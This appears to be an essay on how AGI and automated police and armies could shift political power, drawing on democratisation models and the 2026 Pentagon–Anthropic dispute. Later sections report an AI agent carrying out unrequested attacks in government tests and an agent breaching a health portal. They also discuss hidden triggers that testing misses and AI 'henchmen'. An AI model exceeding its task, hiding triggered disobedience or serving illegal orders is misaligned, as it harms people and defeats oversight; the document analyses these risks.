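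An enforcer who uses remote-controlled weapons still needs the consent of their pilots, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, although distance may make it easier to obey. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person, which removes that chance to refuse and leaves the decision to whoever sent it. A US Defense Department directive of January 2023 required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous ones.

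Even partial automation could make a ruler less dependent on his soldiers. If each pilot could supervise a hundred drones, a ruler could do without 99 out of 100 pilots and keep the most loyal. He would need full automation only if he could not find even that many loyal pilots.

### Whether cheap drones help rebels

A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions. If anyone can buy one, drones might spread military power through the population as muskets once did. Rebels in Myanmar have used commercial and home-made drones to attack army bases, and the rebels who overthrew Syria's government in December 2024 used drones too. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian airfields with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia. A state planned that operation for more than a year, but the drones were small and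 cheap.

The UnHerd essay doubts that drones will help rebels much, because states can mass-produce them and will probably be able to trace whoever launches an attack. Myanmar's army responded to the rebels' early lead by buying many drones and jammers of its own. When both sides can buy the same cheap weapon, it helps rebels mainly if it is especially good at hitting targets governments can't hide, such as power lines and data centres.

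One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks the outcome depends on who turns out to be the decisive fighter. Governments would have to win over a large class of skilled people if it is a young engineer with a drone, but only a few executives and some thousands of engineers if it is the head of a company with an AI model worth billions.

Advanced AI probably favours the second outcome, because it depends on things that are hard to make at home. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and drone makers around the world depend on Chinese motors, magnets and batteries. Communications can be just as concentrated. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Rebels who rely on a supplier like this can lose the use of their weapons if it cuts them off. A small model that runs on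 the drone would be harder to cut off, which is one reason freely available models could spread military power more widely.

In a more extreme scenario, MacAskill suggests that a country or even a company at the technological frontier might build an overwhelming force quickly and in secret, because a lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit into one large aircraft hangar. This calculation covers only volume and leaves open how such small machines would carry enough power to travel far, find their targets and get past nets or closed windows.

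Winning a battle also differs from governing afterwards. One reader of the same online essay argued that robots could not secure a mine against a truly hostile population, because insurgents can always sabotage it, so a ruler would still need people to accept his government. The essay's defenders replied that a ruler who wants only the mine does not need their acceptance. The first reader answered that this is true only if the ruler is willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby.

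Much of the disagreement is therefore about how cruel the ruler would be. Modern insurgents have often won by inflicting more deaths and expense than an occupier would accept. With robots, fewer of the occupier's soldiers would die, and a ruler who earned nothing from the local people's work would lose little by expelling them. Foreign reactions, conscience and skilled saboteurs could still restrain the ruler.

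### The people still needed

Even a force with no soldiers at the front depends on many people today. Technicians replace motors and batteries, drivers deliver fuel and ammunition, and programmers update software when the enemy finds a new way to jam the machines. Others run satellites, check intelligence and choose targets. The force also depends on factory workers, miners, chip engineers and power station staff, many of them in foreign countries where the ruler cannot punish them.

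These people could refuse, but they are in a different position from the soldiers in Petrograd. A chip engineer does not see the crowd and may not know where her chips end up. A factory strike also takes time to affect a force with a year's stockpile of drones. Such refusals matter more in a long war with high losses than in a single night of arrests. Repair crews and programmers are closer to the fighting and could stop it sooner.

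AGI would probably not replace all these people at once. A ruler would need mechanics as long as robots break down in ways that only people can fix, and foreign suppliers until he can make advanced chips at home. A government might automate its police years before it could automate its supply chain, because policing uses far less equipment than a war. For a time, citizens could then face machines that would not refuse an order, while the government still depended on people abroad to replace worn-out machines.

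## How elections and constitutions bind those who hold force

Anyone strong enough to protect people's property is also strong enough to take it. An absolute ruler can promise not to, but as Olson pointed out, no judge can hold him to the promise. Constitutions and elections are attempts to solve this problem. They work only if the people who command soldiers and police would lose something by ignoring the constitution or the election result.

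### England after 1688

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England often ran short of money. They forced rich subjects to lend to them, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying most of his debts to London's goldsmith bankers. In 1688 a group of leading politicians invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to invade, and James II fled. Under the settlement that followed, the king could not tax or suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and an act of 1701 took away his power to dismiss judges at will.

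In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this settlement made the government's promises believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later, because people had become much more willing to lend. The interest rate on some long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. The king could no longer default on his own, because Parliament controlled the money and many lenders had allies there. The Crown's opponents had also removed two kings in forty years, so the next king had reason to fear removal too. Even with property secure, the government collected far more in taxes after 1688 than before, but it did so with Parliament's agreement.

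*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), by Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the constitutional settlement of 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch rates, so some of their later fall may have had little to do with the constitution. Britain did borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, so the settlement probably helped in the end. But if lenders took a generation to trust Parliament, a new constitutional promise about AI wealth might convince few people when it mattered most.

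The settlement also protected some people much better than others. According to *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), less than 10% of British adults could vote before 1832. Parliament protected the property of the people it represented but passed thousands of enclosure acts that ended poorer villagers' rights to use common land.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Removing a king takes many people acting together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast used a simple game to show why people often fail to do this. In a version with invented numbers, a ruler can take 4 units of wealth from either of two groups, A and B. Resisting costs each group 1 unit and works only if both groups resist.

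If the ruler robs B, B would be willing to lose 1 by resisting to save 4. But A would lose 1 and save nothing, so it doesn't help B, especially if the ruler gives it part of the loot. B can't win alone, so it gives in.

A has more reason to help stop the ruler if it expects to be the next victim. Suppose he would otherwise rob each group every second year, costing each of them 2 units a year on average. Both groups would then gain by paying 1 unit once to stop him for good. However, nothing guarantees that they will cooperate. A ruler who always robs B and spares A could stay in power indefinitely.

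The groups also need to agree on what they are resisting. If half the country thinks a new tax is theft and the other half thinks it is fair, they won't rise up together. Weingast argues that constitutions matter because a clear written limit lets everyone recognise a breach and expect others to react to it. His example is England, where Charles II rewrote town charters to keep his Whig opponents out of Parliament, and his Tory supporters went along with it. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined forces against him, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed things no king could do again.

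South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but crowds gathered outside and 190 members got in. They voted unanimously to end martial law, including some members of Yoon's own party, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It credited the quick end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

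Everyone in South Korea could see soldiers at the parliament, but AI could make breaches of a constitution much less visible. A government that could study each citizen separately might freeze a few thousand accounts a week, giving a different plausible reason for each, so that no large group would have reason to act at the same time. Citizens could also use AI to compare their cases and spot a pattern, if they had access to the records.

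Weingast's game also assumes that the two groups will defeat the ruler if they both resist. If the ruler's automated forces could defeat both groups at once, even perfect agreement about the constitution would not deter the ruler.

### Bargains among armed elites

Often no single ruler commands all the force in a country. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), North, John Wallis and Weingast describe how leaders who could each start a war keep the peace by sharing out privileges, such as land, offices and trading monopolies. These privileges are worth more in peacetime, so each leader has something to lose by fighting. The leaders also deny these privileges to everyone else, because competition would make them less valuable. They respect each other's property up to a point, but have much less reason to respect an outsider's.

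A few societies moved from personal privileges to rights that apply to everybody. North and his co-authors think the elites in these societies had already, for their own benefit, accepted the rule of law among themselves, created organisations that could outlive their founders, and put the armed forces under political control so that no faction had its own army. Extending legal rights to other people was then a smaller step.

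A president, an army command and an AI company that each controlled some of a country's automated forces might reach a similar bargain. The bargain could protect the company's data centres without protecting a small shareholder's dividends. It would last only while none of the three could defeat the others. If one side's systems improved much faster than the others', that side would want better terms, and its partners might attack before it was strong enough to insist on them.

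### When revolt pays

Elections give some protection to people outside these bargains. But elites often controlled the army when they granted the vote, so it is not obvious why they let a poorer majority tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. If two people want the same piece of fruit where there is no law, the stronger one takes it. De jure power comes from political institutions. Britain's Labour Party had no army, but it governed in 2005 because it had won an election.

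In Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the answer is that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. A rich elite receives a share θ of all income, and the citizens divide the remaining 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, they always win and take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. They are then left with 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays if:

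θ > μ

Suppose the rich receive half of all income (θ = 0.5) and a revolt would destroy 40% of all income (μ = 0.4). The citizens have 50% now and would have 60% of the original total after a revolt, so the elite has reason to fear one. If the rich instead receive 90% and a revolt would destroy 95%, revolting would cut the citizens' income from 10% of the original total to 5%, so the elite is safe even though this society is far more unequal.

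AGI could move a country towards the second case. If most income came from data centres, a revolt that wrecked them would leave little to share. An elite might increase μ on purpose, for example by setting its systems to delete themselves if anyone seized the site.

The assumption that revolts always succeed is unrealistic, particularly against automated police. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability s and that citizens who fail lose everything. If they are indifferent to risk, revolt pays if:

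s(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

With θ = 0.9 and μ = 0.4, the citizens revolt only if their chance of success is at least 17%. If robots reduced that chance to 5%, the citizens would not revolt. But if the rich then increased their share to 99%, a 5% chance would be worth taking, because the citizens would have little to lose. Better weapons make revolt less attractive and greater inequality makes it more attractive, so we can't tell the overall effect of AGI from the formula alone. Real people also care about their absolute standard of living. Someone who lived comfortably on a tiny share of a huge economy would be unlikely to risk her life for a larger share.

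### Why a temporary threat can lead to lasting votes

Even when citizens would gain from revolting, an elite could try to buy them off, but this is difficult because the citizens' power doesn't last. They might be able to organise during a recession or after a lost war, but they know that once they go home, the elite will have no reason to keep paying.

In an example with invented numbers, the rich are 10% of the population and receive half of all income. The highest workable tax is 50%, because the rich would hide their income from a higher one. Sharing the revenue equally among everyone raises the citizens' share of income from 50% to 70%. A revolt would leave them with 60%. They value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's.

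Under democracy the citizens vote for the 50% tax every year. If the elite stays in power, it pays only in years when the citizens can threaten it. The table gives the average share of today's income that the citizens can expect under each arrangement, with more weight on earlier years.

| Chance of a threat in any later year | Payments only under threat | Revolt | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
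| 44% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 66% | 60% | 70% |

If threats of revolt are rare, the citizens prefer revolt to the elite's promises, and the elite has to give them the vote. If threats are common, payments are enough, because the citizens can expect to threaten revolt again soon. If threats arise in 80% of years, a tax of about 30% in those years would be enough to prevent revolt. A reputation for keeping promises would let the elite use payments in more situations, but Acemoglu shows that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

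The best-organised citizens may therefore be the least likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's rulers, who faced Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, introduced a welfare state but kept real power until the upheaval at the end of the First World War. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote earlier.

Sometimes elites gave up property instead. After the communists' victory in China, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Neither became a democracy until much later. A threat of revolution can thus protect poor people even if nobody revolts, but owners can still lose their estates.

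### How well the model fits history

British politicians talked as if they feared revolution. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate to 813,000 but left 23 million people without a vote. Parliament saw no need to extend the vote further in the 1850s, but it did so in 1867, after a sharp recession and riots in London's Hyde Park. Working-class voters then became the majority in every urban constituency.

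Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, and that inequality fell in the last decades of the nineteenth century. But the 1927 figure comes after a world war, and Scheve and Stasavage found that wars did much more than votes to raise top tax rates. The link between voting and redistribution is therefore weaker than it looks.

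Aidt and Franck (2015) tested more closely whether fear led to reform in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*. They studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm workers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter jobs, and counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Where there had been more riots nearby, voters elected more politicians who supported reform. Only 344,000 people could vote, so these were relatively privileged people choosing to share their power after seeing violence at first hand. The result is good evidence that unrest influenced voters, but weaker evidence of their reasons, since some may have sympathised with the rioters instead of fearing them.

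Fear was one motive among several. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, by the same two economists, examines the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by a single vote. Peaceful agitation, mass support for reform and political self-interest all influenced how members voted.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, instead explain the 1832 act as part of a wider effort to control the executive. The Whigs first gave Parliament more power over government spending, then made it more independent of the Crown by changing how people elected its members. Soon afterwards, the government spent heavily on professional police. On their account, people accepted a stronger police force because they were more confident that ministers couldn't misuse it. This order of events is relevant to automated police because a legislature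 has the most bargaining power before it pays for the machines, and much less once somebody else commands them.

Evidence from other countries is mixed but broadly supports the idea that the threat of revolution can encourage democratic reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats led to democratic reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa as well as in Britain.

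Evidence from Russia partly supports the model's odd prediction that well-organised citizens get less representation. In 1864 the tsar's government created local assemblies called zemstvos and decided how many seats peasants would get in each district. Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel and colleagues compared these seat numbers with records of earlier peasant unrest in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018). Peasants got fewer seats in districts with more frequent unrest, as the model predicts. But the later pattern of redistribution did not fit the model's explanation, in which elites grant representation because they can't otherwise commit to future transfers. Officials may simply not have wanted to give rebellious peasants a platform.

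The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once citizens have it. That assumption failed in France, where all men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848 but new restrictions in 1850 excluded 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drop the assumption and let the rich stage coups. In their model, democracy is least likely to survive in very unequal societies, because the rich have more to gain by ending it. If AGI concentrated wealth as much as Trammell and Patel expect, such coups would be a serious danger.

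### When elites no longer need anyone

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks AGI could remove the reasons elites had for sharing power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that owners of capital have always depended on other people's work and skills. European elites made concessions partly because strikes and riots stopped production and threatened their safety. If machines did the work and the policing, unrest would harm elites much less.

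He compares this future unfavourably with feudalism. A medieval lord was far richer than his peasants, but he couldn't grow his own food, and he needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. A rich family with AGI might need none of them. If it owned a car factory, it could make robots there instead of cars, and use them to farm its land and clean its house. The government would also find the family hard to tax, because the family would sell nothing. The family would have no material reason to support schools or a basic income for everybody else.

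Rival groups within an elite have also sometimes used elections to decide peacefully who governs, but a small group that controlled AI might have few disagreements left to settle this way. In the worst version of Carvalho's scenario, the elite sees no reason to keep the rest of humanity alive. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says AI could instead bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

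Several parts of the scenario assume more complete AI than might exist for some time. The family's robots need chips, metals and spare parts that no single estate can produce, so the family would still have to trade with others and rely on someone to enforce its contracts. Its neighbours might also want its land. Elites who could do without workers could still need protection from one another, so they might keep some courts, though not necessarily ones that ordinary people could use.

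Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot. This practice, called sortition, was used in ancient Athens, and many countries still select juries this way. Randomly chosen citizens would share more of the public's interests than politicians with ties to AI companies. They might know less about government, but he thinks expertise will matter less when AI can supply it. Sortition would not give anyone a new reason to obey the government, however, so an elite that could ignore an elected parliament could also ignore a randomly selected one. The proposal would help most while officials and soldiers still took a parliament's votes seriously.

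### Resistance before AGI arrives

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which human influence gradually declines, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out conflict and organised opposition. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing pushes in the other direction. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people act on what they expect. Savers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Similarly, fear of AGI could cause political upheaval before anyone has built it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

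The criticism applies in part to Carvalho, although it was not aimed at him. He does call for political action from ordinary citizens, but his worst case assumes that this action fails or comes too late.

Some workers have already won limits on automation by striking. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes a strike by American dockworkers, who demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups had bargaining power because they could stop work that employers needed. People would lose that power under AGI, so these strikes don't show that resistance would succeed later.

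It is also unclear how many people would join in. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear losing their jobs to AI, though a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect. An angry public does not always defend democracy. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, when Hitler took power. People frightened by AGI might support a leader who promised to control the technology and then kept it for himself.

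Still, Jedlička's argument about expectations fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Workers and soldiers today have de facto power that might soon disappear, which gives them a strong reason to exchange it for lasting rights while they can still strike or refuse to serve. A one-off payment would be a poor exchange, for the same reason that nineteenth-century citizens could not rely on payments alone.

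### Whether rights can outlast the power behind them

Acemoglu's slides describe de jure power as more persistent than de facto power. Abolishing elections requires openly breaking a familiar rule, while a promise of future payments can be broken just by not paying. Voting rights can also help people organise. PoliSciData's *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, a summary of research by Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon-Ablan, reports that petitioning increased in places that gained representation in 1832, partly because civic groups became more active. The reform thus helped organise people who would defend it and demand more.

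Institutions can also survive in name only. Argentina's constitution of 1853 gave all men the vote, but fraud was so common that the country wasn't a democracy in practice until it reformed its elections in 1912. Citizens of an automated state might likewise keep electing a parliament that controlled very little.

A more basic limit of the historical evidence is that voting rights have never had to outlast ordinary people's ability to cause a crisis. In nineteenth-century Britain, the threat of revolution faded after each reform, but it could always return, and any government that tried to take back the vote would have risked new riots and strikes. AGI might end that ability permanently. Habit, belief in democracy and the risks of staging a coup could still protect elections for years afterwards. How many years is a guess, and a shareholder who planned to live on her dividends for fifty years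 would be relying on that protection to last as long.

### Limits that work because people refuse

Constitutions often depend on officials who will not carry out an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that designers should give AI agents a similar duty by making them refuse to break the law, even when their owners tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to the person in charge and would not fear prison. They consider the duty especially important for AI systems that do government work.

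Some legal limits would be much easier to automate than others:

| Limit | Who can refuse today | What an automated official would need |
|---|---|---|
| The government may spend only what the legislature approves | Treasury staff | A reliable record of the vote |
| Police need a warrant to search a home | Police officers and judges | A judge's signature that nobody can forge |
| A president's power ends on a fixed date | Guards, officers and civil servants | A trusted record of who won the election |
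| Police may not attack a lawful protest | Police officers and soldiers | A judgement about what the crowd is doing |
| Emergency powers require a real emergency | Commanders, legislators and judges | A judgement about disputed facts |

In the first three cases, the system mostly checks whether something has happened. A ruler might find it harder to force a payment through a system that requires proof of a parliamentary vote than to intimidate a clerk. The last two cases require the system to decide who is right in a political conflict, often using information from the government that wants to act. A ruler could give it false reports of an armed uprising.

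A ruler may also be able to change the law before giving the order. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. Parliament voted after the government had arrested the communist members or driven them into hiding, and with Nazi stormtroopers in the building. A machine built to follow the law would have had to determine whether the act was valid. If it accepted the official record, it would have enforced whatever Hitler's government decreed.

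Human officials also protect people by applying the law less strictly than it requires. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth, to save the thief's life. An AI judge that followed the law exactly would have sentenced more people to death. An AI judge allowed to depart from the law out of mercy would also have room to depart from it for other reasons, including to help the government.

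Machines would also refuse orders differently from people. Some human officials object to an order while others carry it out, so a ruler can look for more willing officials but may not find enough. Ten thousand police robots with the same software would probably all make the same decision. If the software correctly refused an illegal order, the ruler would have no police to carry it out. If it mistakenly obeyed, there might be no dissenting officers to slow its execution. Using systems from several developers would reduce this risk, though a ruler could then give each order to the system most likely to accept it.

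All of these safeguards depend on who can change the software. A ministry that can update its robots might remove the rule about illegal orders overnight, which would be much harder to do with a soldier's conscience. A constitution could require a court and a parliamentary committee to approve every update, and the machines could reject any update that lacked either approval. Independent inspectors would need to check that the machines in use really ran the approved version. If they found that the ministry had bypassed the approval requirement, they could tell the public and the courts, but somebody would still need the means to switch the machines off.

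## Who would command automated police and armies

Someone could switch off a robot police force by cutting the electricity to its computers, closing its operators' accounts or blocking its next software update. Different people hold these powers today, and many of them work for private companies. Command of automated forces would go to whoever could use enough of these powers and keep others from using the rest.

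### Where people can control an AI system

A police force with a copy of an AI system's weights and enough chips can run the system without asking the company that trained it. If the police instead use the system over the internet, they need an account, which the company can close in minutes. The table lists the main points of control and who usually held them in late 2026.

| Point of control | What it lets someone do | Who usually holds it |
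|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or copy the system | The developer and the cloud companies that host it, or anyone at all if the developer has published them |
| Chips | Run the system, or refuse to sell others the means to run it | Cloud and AI companies own most of those in use; Nvidia designs most new ones and TSMC in Taiwan makes them |
| Electricity | Shut down a site | Data centre operators and power companies |
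| Updates | Change how the system behaves | The developer trains new versions, but a customer with its own copy can decline them |
| Access accounts | Admit, limit or shut out users | Developers and cloud companies, or an army that runs its own copy |
| Legal orders | Require any of these people to act | Governments and courts, mostly within their own territory |

Legal orders reach every other row, but only if somebody carries them out.

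A few companies own the most capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the highest of any model in September 2026. Models that anyone can download are some way behind. One of the best is from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which reports a score of 46.3 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Nobody knows how much a 12-point gap would matter on a battlefield. A government that downloads such a model gives up some capability, but no company can switch the system off.

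Chips and data centres are harder to get. Nvidia earned $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company and can draw about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. These figures don't give anyone's share of the world's computing power, but they do show that the equipment behind the best systems is expensive and that much of it sits in places the police can easily find.

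A chip maker also can't cut off a government as quickly as a company that can close the government's account, which takes effect at once. Nvidia can refuse to sell a government more chips, but the ones it has already sold keep working until they wear out.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, disagreed openly about who decides how an army uses AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked for a contract that allowed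 "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The court pointed out that labelling the company a supply chain risk treats it as a danger to national security, while compelling it to supply Claude treats it as essential.

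Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Several agencies blocked Claude within days, but Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. An army that had built its weapons around one company's model might need much longer to replace it.

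Anthropic's two bans existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it to do. A developer can then influence how the model is used only through what it trained into the model before delivery and by deciding whether to supply the next version. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

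Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with it in work unrelated to the military.

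A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

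The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The California judge focused mostly on why the government acted and how far it went, and found no sign that Anthropic could interfere with a copy it had already delivered. The Washington majority considered how Anthropic might design future copies.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's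 Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

So far the Pentagon has got its way over its own systems by acting as a customer. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. Anthropic lost the business but kept its two bans and its models. In April, White House officials were already discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. Having a model that the government wanted seems to have protected Anthropic at least as much as the courts did during those months.

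Nobody disputed that Anthropic owned Claude, yet the orders put much of the company's income at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the Washington judges declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision, partly because they thought having a court manage military suppliers during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company. The California judgment came exactly six months after the ban, and a smaller company might have gone bankrupt waiting for it.

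### If the state commands the machines

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, one of its senior fellows, said that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But it depends on elections and courts continuing to bind the government after it no longer needs soldiers who might refuse an order, and on the law keeping up with the technology. Amodei worried that the law wasn't keeping up in the case of surveillance.

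If the state stayed within the law, most owners' property would probably be safer than it is now. Police often do little about a stolen bicycle, because a detective's time costs more than the bicycle. Automated police could investigate every theft, and automated bailiffs could collect small debts that aren't worth pursuing today.

Owners who oppose the government would be in more danger. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and was funding opposition parties when police arrested him in October 2003. The government gave his oil company, Yukos, huge tax bills and auctioned its main production business, which came under the control of a state-owned company within days. Many other Russian tycoons kept their fortunes by staying out of politics. An enforcer can thus protect millions of people's property while ruining a few owners as a warning. The Russian state needed prosecutors,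 tax officials and judges to do this, and automating their work could make it easier to do the same to thousands of people.

AI companies would also be vulnerable to state coercion, because they would own the systems that the state most wanted to command. The threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that an American government has considered compelling one of them.

A state might also command machines that it doesn't understand. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's records explaining how Anthropic could do this, and the government later abandoned most of the argument. The Pentagon had been using a special version of Claude for about a year by then, and its officials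 may have misunderstood a system they relied on. But the judge thought they were mainly looking for a reason to punish a critic. If so, the memo is weaker evidence of how well they understood Claude.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't easily follow, so changing suppliers wouldn't solve the problem. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted for the Pentagon, called Claude "a fundamental black box", and her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

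The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before using it. Testers give it realistic work tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. This works well for finding poor performance, but much less well for finding a hidden rule that makes a system disobey on a certain day or for a certain person, because testers would have to guess what triggers it.

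Some governments have more skill than this. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute could learn this only because it had access to a version that ordinary customers never see. A government that commanded a system without such access would have to rely on the developer's word.

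Governments can also be slow to notice when an AI system breaches their networks. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only months later. Human hackers also go unnoticed for months, so the delay may have had little to do with AI. But a government that can't tell when another organisation's AI has entered its systems would struggle to prove that its own police robots took orders only from authorised people.

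### If companies can refuse

Ukraine's army already relied heavily on Starlink when Musk refused to extend the service to Crimea in September 2022. He later said that agreeing would have made his company, SpaceX, complicit in a major act of war. In 2025, Reuters reported that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

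Musk got his way over Crimea simply because his company decided where Starlink worked. Ukraine was fighting for its survival and had its own army and courts, but it could only ask. The United States had much more leverage. It licenses SpaceX's launches and is one of its biggest customers, and in 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract. Both this case and Anthropic's dispute indicate that a company's refusal constrains foreign governments most and its home government least, because the home government can tax it, ban it or send police to its offices.

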